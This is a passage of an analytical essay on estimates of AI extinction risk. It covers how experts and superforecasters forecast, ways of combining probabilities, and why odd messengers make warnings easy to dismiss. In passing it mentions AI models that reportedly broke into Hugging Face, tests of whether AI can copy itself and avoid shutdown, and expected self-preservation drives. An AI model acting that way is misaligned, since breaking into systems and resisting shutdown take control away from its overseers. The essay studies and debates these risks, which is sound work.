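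But the reply does not show that the stated numbers are reliable. Someone who bets on a horse at 10 to 1 has also implied a probability, and may know nothing about horses. We also cannot always infer the probability from the decision, because a government that rejects the billion-dollar measure may think the danger is real but the measure useless.

The reply does support starting from the decision. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to justify a given sacrifice, and only then estimating the risk. This requires much less precision, because someone who can't choose between 1% and 20% still knows that both are above 0.1%. It doesn't settle every case. A quarter of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI close to zero, so for them the risk wouldn't reach even a 0.1%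 threshold.

Masrani argues in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that people don't need probabilities to make decisions. Masrani says they should instead propose several courses of action, criticize them as thoroughly as the decision deserves, and choose the one that best withstands the criticism. People do make many decisions this way. An observer could later work out which odds would have made the choice sensible, but the people making it didn't need those odds.

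Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a difficulty that better data wouldn't remove. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was sure a space mission would deflect it. The probability of extinction would then be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a fatal mistake. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the risk as if people did nothing, but that doesn't work for AI, because if people did nothing there would be no AI. Every p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe, and those who give one rarely say what they assumed. Someone may say 2% because they expect strict regulation, and a politician may then quote the 2% as a reason not to regulate. It would help to ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

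### What a single number hides

A probability also doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. We have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. If we ignore the unseen faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3, but the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6.

Lohn proposes asking experts for the same three quantities: the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and their ignorance, which together add up to 1. Dividing the first by the sum of the first two gives the probability. This shows how two people could disagree enormously while finding the case for catastrophe equally strong:

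| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

The worried expert in this example has hardly any evidence either way, but a listener who heard only "25%" would not know that. Real experts may be nothing like this, since nobody has asked them how strong their evidence is. Lohn admits that the extra numbers, like the probabilities, would be attempts to quantify the unknowable. But asking experts how strong the evidence is against a catastrophe takes almost no effort, and it would at least show which of them worry because they have good evidence for one and which worry only because they lack good evidence against it.

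Listeners easily mistake an expert's guess for a measurement, because most of the percentages they hear, in weather forecasts or before surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares the AI researcher to a financial adviser who gives a client's portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits the number was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed it. Researchers could explain each time that no good model exists, but Valentine notes that this caveat is usually lost when others quote the number.

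An estimate can also be accurate but of little use. Harford recalls planners at a mainframe manufacturer who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures may have been accurate, but the planners had not asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still have to find out what to prevent.

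### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results, because these come true or fail often enough for forecasters to build a record. The 2022 tournament asked for many such forecasts as well as forecasts about extinction. The short-term questions were meant to show whose long-term estimates deserved trust, though some of the people behind the tournament had doubts beforehand. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

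By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
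| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were wrong too, but less so. Each of the four results was only two to four times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would make the four together about 65 times as probable, but only if the results were independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

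An earlier test had a similar outcome. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the least accurate. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the most accurate.

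Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters did worse on AI but made up for it on other questions. For example, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but superforecasters were less so. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting the world to change slowly would have helped with hydrogen and hurt with AI.

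The participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such rules tend to do well on those.

These results undercut the advice of Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that anyone who puts any stock in the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because experts have generally been worse forecasters. In this tournament the experts weren't worse overall, and they were better on AI. But that doesn't mean their 3% estimate for extinction is more accurate than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting whether it would then kill everyone, and the superforecasters' estimates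 stayed low even when they had to assume that powerful AI would arrive.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast well were about as worried as people who had forecast badly. With so few questions, the comparison could have missed a modest link. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. For now, the short-term record gives us almost no reason to prefer one person's estimate of extinction risk over another's.

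### Who counts as an expert

The comparison also depends on who the organizers counted as an expert. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and his impression was that the organizers had chosen the experts for respectable publications on some catastrophic risk. Scott Alexander, who had put the probability of extinction by AI at 33%, felt that such a careful exercise should change his mind. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, and gave McCluskey's account as the main reason he didn't go lower.

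The answer can easily change severalfold depending on which experts are asked. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a 24% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run. A group of leading technical researchers gave 8%, and members of the Greek AI association gave 6%. Few respondents in any survey combine an AI builder's knowledge of how the systems work with an AI risk researcher's knowledge of the arguments about where they might lead.

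Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers on machine learning, and 111 responded, or about 10%. They rated how well they knew certain terms from machine learning and AI safety, and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

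The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety terms. One of these terms was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. They could equally not know the research because they are sceptical, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the worry silly. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

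Gowers's low concern about AI risk rested partly on ignorance, and that ignorance was partly deliberate. Until recently, his objections were mostly the ones that come to mind first, which people who have studied the risk answered long ago. He had also avoided studying it because he feared he would come to believe the risk was large and then have to do something about it. He began to read seriously only when he agreed to advise the new mathematical institute for AI safety.

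Field's own data only weakly support the view that ignorance causes low concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, who were both very familiar with the terms and very concerned, made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. This group alone could produce much of such a weak correlation. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though most of them didn't know the term for the argument that predicts this.

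Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because people learn little about a subject from less than five minutes of reading.

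### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Giving sceptics plenty of time to study the arguments is a better test of whether ignorance explains their low estimates. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who thought the risk was tiny and eleven who thought it was large. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people from the wider effective altruism movement. For eight weeks both groups read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

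The outcome was existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had been getting more attention from policymakers and the public since GPT-4 came out.

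By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of familiarity can't explain why these sceptics stayed at 0.12%, though it may still explain the views of researchers who have never looked into the subject. Doubt about whether powerful AI is possible can't explain the sceptics' estimate either, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

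The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began with the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents when humans arrived. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

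The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes at 30% and the concerned put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Some sceptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying.

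The institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Such a small effect is understandable, because people who expected a single test result to settle their disagreement would already disagree less. But it means the gap will probably still be there in 2030.

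Both groups also cared a great deal about whether their own peers would change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are likely to have learned something new. But it also means the estimates within each group are not independent, so eleven people who say 20% provide much less evidence than eleven people who each reached 20% alone.

### Turning many estimates into one

Shendruk objects that combining expert predictions only turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. Combining did help on the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament, though, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. People erred in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled out. But errors that everyone shares don't cancel, and nearly everyone in the tournament had expected too little progress in AI.

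For extinction, the method of combining the estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts give 0.1%, 5% and 90%. Their mean is 31.7% and their median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, turns each probability into odds, multiplies them and takes the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1}} \approx 0.078$$

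Odds of 0.078 to 1 are a probability of about 7.2%. A headline writer could therefore report 5%, 7% or 32% from the same three answers, and the methods also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 5% | 7.2% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 99% | 34.7% | 5% | 14.8% |

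If the sceptic's estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to about a ninth of its earlier value. For the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, the mean of the final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

Which of these methods is best depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three experts knows the true probability and we have no idea which, we should use the mean. If they have all looked at the same evidence but made different errors in interpreting it, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median is useful when we suspect that some answers are careless or exaggerated.

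The answer also changes if each expert has separate evidence. Lohn takes two experts who give 15% and 20%. If both started from even odds and then found independent evidence, Bayes' rule combines their estimates into 4.2%, which is lower than either because each expert found reasons to think a catastrophe less likely. If both started at 1% instead, each must have found strong evidence for a catastrophe, and the same estimates combine to about 81%. If they had only read the same articles, the geometric mean of their odds would give about 17%. Surveys almost never ask people what probability they started from or what evidence they used, so we can't tell which calculation applies.

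The choice of average matters even for one person who is unsure about the risk. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. On this analysis, we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if so, it doesn't follow that we should act as if the risk were that low. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an urn contains no black balls and a 20% chance that half of its balls are black. The urn is probably harmless, but the chance of drawing a black ball is still 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and someone deciding whether to draw needs that mean.

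## Why unusual messengers make a risk easy to dismiss

Averages matter only to people who have decided to think about the risk, and many observers never do. Someone who hears that a blogger expects AI to kill everyone may have only a few minutes and no way to check the argument, so they look at the blogger instead. They find that the blogger holds several other unusual opinions. The prediction also sounds like the plot of a film, and repeating it to colleagues would be embarrassing. The danger then seems unreal to them, although they have learned nothing about AI.

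Psychologists have run experiments on most of these steps, though rarely with warnings about AI.

### A quick look at the speaker

People can judge a speaker much faster than they can judge an argument. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety, uses Yudkowsky as an example. He may have reasons for being 99% sure of doom under certain assumptions, but his audience won't wait for him to explain them all and will "just move on with their busy day, and assume he's crazy."

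In 1981 the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played students a recording that argued for a compulsory final exam in their main subject. Some students believed the exam would start the next year, and others believed it would start in ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the experimenters attributed them either to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated before it started responded mainly to their supposed source. Most people who hear warnings of a catastrophe that may be decades away, or may never come, are probably in much the same position as the students who would have graduated.

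People can also understand an argument and reject it because of where it came from. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One article claimed that engineers could already build an atomic submarine. Some students were told it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The US Navy launched an atomic submarine in 1954. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 23% when the source seemed trustworthy and 7% when it didn't, although they remembered the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference had gone, presumably because the students still remembered the claim but no longer connected it with its source. This forgetting may not help much with AI, because the same few names accompany the warning every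 time.

The obvious test for AI would be to give people the same extinction warning under several names, such as an obscure blogger, a Nobel laureate and a general, but such an experiment is hard to find. The best recent experiment that varies the messenger is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four groups that read a short text, either favourable or unfavourable to AI, from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised it by about 20 points from either source.

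The message mattered a great deal, with little effect from the messenger. That may not hold for unusual messengers, because people are used to hearing about technology from scientists and journalists. Hovland and Weiss found that the source had a large effect when they compared Oppenheimer with Pravda, and an eccentric stranger may be closer in credibility to Pravda than to a journalist.

Two studies of AI risk used different messengers, but other things varied too. In one of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, experts who read a text by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, found it more convincing than other experts found the texts they were given. Those texts included a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Russell is the more conventional authority, but he also makes a different argument, and only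 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

The other study is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. In July, the research firm played its focus groups a script that said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three names with the story of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and it reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". It gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script. The result suggests that famous names aren't enough to make a strange claim believable, but it doesn't show how much worse an unknown eccentric would have done.

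In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The sources people did trust included university AI researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists. For a long time, the public rarely heard the warning from such people. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the founders of the field wanted to work as quietly as possible because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. *Messages, frames and messengers* reports that as late as 2026, a communications specialist looked for organizations that train doctors, clergy and other trusted people to talk about AI safety and found none.

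### What else the speaker believes

In 2024 the New Yorker profiled Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI authors. The profile, *O.K., Doomer*, opens in her West Berkeley apartment, which has air purifiers, a pantry full of long-lasting food and a machine for testing RNA at home. Readers see all this before they hear about her work. This is a good opening for a magazine article, but it also gives readers a type of person to connect with worry about AI.

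The "halo effect" is the tendency for one impression of a person to colour the others. A good-looking speaker seems cleverer, and a speaker with one strange belief seems less reliable about everything. Nadia Bashir and colleagues found something similar with activists in 2013. Participants saw typical feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant. In one experiment, people read an article urging them to live more sustainably. They were less willing to follow its advice if the author's profile mentioned rallies outside chemical laboratories than if it mentioned social events to raise money. Bashir's team measured what people were willing to do, so participants may have believed the article but not wanted to resemble its author.

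Experts do this too. One respondent in Field's survey wrote that a text's reasoning "smells strongly" of the books of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who predicts human-level AI from the growth of computing power. The respondent also explained what was wrong with such reasoning. The essay on AI scares describes a similar mixture of argument and association in its author's friend, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at DeepMind. He thought that dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came, and that those who talked about extinction seemed like a cult. His view of the technology was a real objection, but it also made those people look more foolish, which gave him less reason to ask whether they had an answer.

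A speaker's odd reputation also affects people who might vouch for them. Grace writes in *world spirit sock stack* that, under present norms, others can blame Alice for associating with Bob if they find Bob objectionable. A respected scientist who privately shares the worry therefore has a reason to keep quiet. If enough scientists keep quiet, outsiders hear the worry only from odd people and conclude that no one else shares it.

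Hurford's *You have a set amount of "weirdness points"* (2014) turns the halo effect into advice for effective altruists. It argues that people can voice only so many strange opinions before listeners stop taking them seriously, so they should choose the ones that would do the most good. Someone who asks friends to give away half their income, stop eating animal products, sign up to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing. Someone who dresses conventionally and argues for one of these has a better chance. Hurford also suggested that effective altruists might mostly leave AI risk to Yudkowsky's institute, so that it would not put people off their other causes. He admitted he didn't have strong evidence for any of this.

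In 1958, the social psychologist Edwin Hollander introduced the theory of "idiosyncrasy credits", in which members of a group earn credit by following its norms and contributing to its goals, and use it up by deviating from those norms. A member who runs out loses influence. In an experiment two years later, Hollander placed an accomplice in small groups working on a problem. The accomplice was usually right but sometimes broke the group's agreed procedures. He had more influence if he followed the rules at first and broke them later than if he broke them from the start.

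In Hollander's theory people can earn more credits, whereas Hurford's title suggests a fixed supply. The difference matters for AI because most people first heard of the early messengers through their strangest claim and had never seen them be right about anything ordinary. Hinton, by contrast, had decades of successful research behind him when he left Google. Hollander's theory implies that this record let him say strange things and still be taken seriously, but the theory is about people who work together, and newspaper readers may not keep track of who has been right before.

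A commenter on Hurford's post noted that some people seem odd for reasons they can't change, such as an unusual appearance or a neurological condition. If everyone has the same fixed allowance of weirdness points, these people have used up much of theirs before they speak. The commenter had always been "fairly weird", and after reading about the idea had begun to feel that every odd thing they did harmed the cause.

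### A story people have seen before

The claim that machines might kill everyone sounds strange even when an ordinary person makes it. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes the rule of thumb that makes such a claim hard to believe: the less something resembles what we are used to, the less probable we think it is. The rule usually works well, as when we assume that eggs won't unscramble themselves.

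Yudkowsky thinks the rule of dismissing claims that sound absurd misleads us in three situations. The first is when we know the underlying laws, as with a helium balloon, which rises although most objects fall. The second is when we have good abstract evidence, such as a set of medical studies, but ignore it because the conclusion sounds silly. The third is when the rule has stopped working because the world is changing, which he believes is true of most predictions that reach 50 years ahead. In 1913, prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for selling company shares on the promise that it would soon be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic. They called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading".

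Yudkowsky also claims that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by calling things absurd. Readers objected that he was remembering the absurd-sounding predictions that came true and forgetting those that didn't. One reader pointed out that "absurd" can mean either that a claim sounds implausible or that its probability is tiny, and that people easily confuse the two.

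The size of the number makes a large difference. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one of them comes true. Someone who gave each of them 1% gave this result a probability of

$$0.99^9 \times 0.01 \approx 0.9\%$$

Someone who said "I don't know" and gave each of the ten predictions a 50% chance assigned a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, to what actually happened. The person who called the predictions absurd did about nine times better. But if "absurd" had meant one in a million, that person would have done about a thousand times worse than the one who didn't know. The feeling that a claim is absurd doesn't come with a number, so people can easily treat it as a reason for near-certainty.

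Finding a claim absurd can also stop people from investigating it. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans and therefore sees no need to think about evolution any further. Better evidence wouldn't help him because he wouldn't look at it.

Films make AI risk even easier to dismiss. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, write that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine losing control of machines, but also leave the impression that this belongs with superhero villains. When Field asked AI experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies". Standard accounts of the risk don't require consciousness, so this expert was rejecting the film version.

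Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. But the test measured what would move people to act, and in polls the paper cites, around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people may therefore accept the worry when a pollster mentions it but otherwise never think about it.

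The paper also offers explanations unrelated to films or odd messengers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The test did not distinguish between these explanations. The evidence for the first is also weaker than the paper suggests, since 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and found no effect.

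People don't always dismiss a claim that resembles science fiction. In the August round of the Engagious tests, the script included an open admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, followed by the Hugging Face story. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and many were horrified. Once they had a real case, the fiction seems to have helped them see what was frightening about it.

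### The smoke-filled room

Some people who aren't put off by the speaker or the resemblance to science fiction still say nothing, because nobody around them seems worried. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and a few minutes later let in white smoke through a wall vent. They watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened and filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

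In Latané and Darley's experiment, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Only 10% reported it when they sat with two actors who, according to a textbook from Macmillan, looked up briefly and went back to their questionnaires. In five of the eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody said anything, even when the smoke made them cough.

The students who stayed might have been afraid of looking foolish, or they might have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, and the students said they had decided it probably wasn't smoke. In another experiment by the pair, participants heard someone having a seizure over an intercom. Everyone who believed they were the only listener went to help, but only 31% of those who believed four others were listening had tried to help by the time the seizure ended.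 They couldn't see how the others were reacting, so they had probably assumed someone else would help.

With AI, a researcher may stay silent for fear of ridicule, a journalist may infer from that silence that experts aren't worried, and a reader may assume that the government is taking care of the risk. When most people are silent, the first person to raise an alarm can also look strange, even if there was nothing strange about them before.

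### Will there be a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) applies the experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else can hear the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for going. In his view, people who think uncertainty stops them from acting on AI are really held back by fear of how they would look.

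He then argues that no event will make it equally safe to act on AI. Whenever a machine does something impressive, critics can say the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they are right. People once thought beating the world chess champion would take something close to general intelligence, but in 1997 a narrow program did it. Researchers can't rely on their own experience either, because work at the frontier always feels difficult. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

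Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no model of how the field would progress and had been saying what sounded sober. But a person can have good reasons to think something is far off without being able to say what will happen first.

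Grace (2021) accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, which she calls "fear shame", but doubts that fire alarms work mainly by relieving it. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to leave. Grace thinks that alarms mostly help in less mysterious ways, such as waking people up. They also give a nervous person a reason to cite other than their own fear, and in a school or dormitory they mean that someone in authority wants everybody out. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested more simply that people have practised leaving at the sound since childhood.

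Grace believes that groups usually respond to danger gradually. For example, someone asks whether anybody else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. People who speak up early risk embarrassment, but they make it less embarrassing for the next person. Shame about seeming afraid slows this process without stopping it. Grace therefore thinks people should keep following the evidence and correct for a tendency to be too calm, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they should act now because they will never feel sure that acting is acceptable.

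Yudkowsky also expected the evidence to stay about as murky as it was in 2017 until very near the end, while Grace expected both the evidence and the public reaction to keep developing. Events since then look more like what Grace expected. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's Anthropic resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. According to Fortune (2026), the two posts were nearly identical, but the reach and the political climate had changed. Views are a poor measure of belief, though, and many people will have read Coxon's post to laugh at it.

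Yudkowsky could accept these facts too. He wrote that the signs might become so blatant shortly before the end that people would start to find it acceptable to say AGI is 10 or 15 years away, and that others would protest even then. It is hard to tell during such a period which side is right.

### A mathematician who looked away

Gowers put off studying AI risk because he was afraid of what he would feel obliged to do if the arguments convinced him. This had little to do with how the messengers seemed to him. He knew that many very intelligent people were worried, but climate change was his "anxiety of choice". He asked himself whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* in the same way. Someone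 told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it.

This account suggests another way a warning can fail, one that doesn't involve embarrassment in front of colleagues. Someone who expects that being convinced would mean giving up a lot has a reason not to hear the argument. The stranger and larger the claim, the more they might have to give up.

Because Gowers had avoided the subject, he had only what he calls layer-1 arguments, which have standard replies in layer 2, which in turn have replies in layer 3, and so on. It annoys him when people who deny climate change use a layer-1 argument that a quick Google search would answer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording was never released. Gowers suspects that his arguments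 were too basic to interest Yudkowsky, though there were also problems with the sound.

Three hours of conversation with the best-known messenger did not get Gowers to study the subject. He started after Jacob Tsimerman asked him to advise the new institute. Tsimerman, a mathematician, had just won a Fields Medal and was giving up research in mathematics to work on AI safety. Gowers gives other reasons for accepting, and AI had also advanced a good deal since the conversation, so we can't tell how much it mattered that a fellow mathematician was asking. At a conference dinner, another mathematician who had moved into AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Gowers had been avoiding that book too, and the reviews had not led him to expect much, but he read it within 24 hours and found it better than expected.

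## When facts about the speaker count, once the argument is heard

When Gowers finished the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he knew their arguments, so facts about the two authors should have mattered less to him than before he opened it. Probability theory gives a fairly exact account of how much less, and explains why most people should still care who is speaking even after hearing the whole argument.

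### Four speakers

Yudkowsky gave this account in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), using an imaginary listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising statement about rocks, and Arthur thinks it 10% likely. Then David and Ernie, whose backgrounds Arthur doesn't know, each explain a claim about physics. David's explanation is detailed and includes references, and Arthur thinks his claim 90% likely. Ernie's contains several leaps of faith, though he says it is the best he can give, and Arthur thinks his claim 10% likely.

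Suppose Barry and Charles now both present equally good, full technical cases, and the references check out. Barry's lead over Charles almost disappears. But when Arthur learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David stays as far ahead as before. Someone who fully understands an argument has little left to learn from the speaker's credentials, while knowing the credentials still leaves a listener wanting to hear the argument.

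This follows from how the facts depend on one another. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who come across those arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for the claim only by way of the arguments:

truth of the claim → quality of the argument → who endorses it

One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the claim. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night, and makes the path slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery path a probability of 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and should still say 90% after learning that it is night. Arguments and endorsements work in the same way:

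$$P(\text{true}|\text{argument, endorsement}) = P(\text{true}|\text{argument})$$

This principle is convenient for a writer who never attended university, but the principle itself implies that this is no reason to doubt it, because the argument for it is short enough for anyone to check.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hearer gives a neglected risk a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the risk is real, the argument for it is good with probability 0.8. If the risk isn't real, the argument is good with probability 0.1, because people sometimes find strong arguments for false claims. Respected people endorse the warning with probability 0.5 if the argument is good and 0.2 if it is bad.

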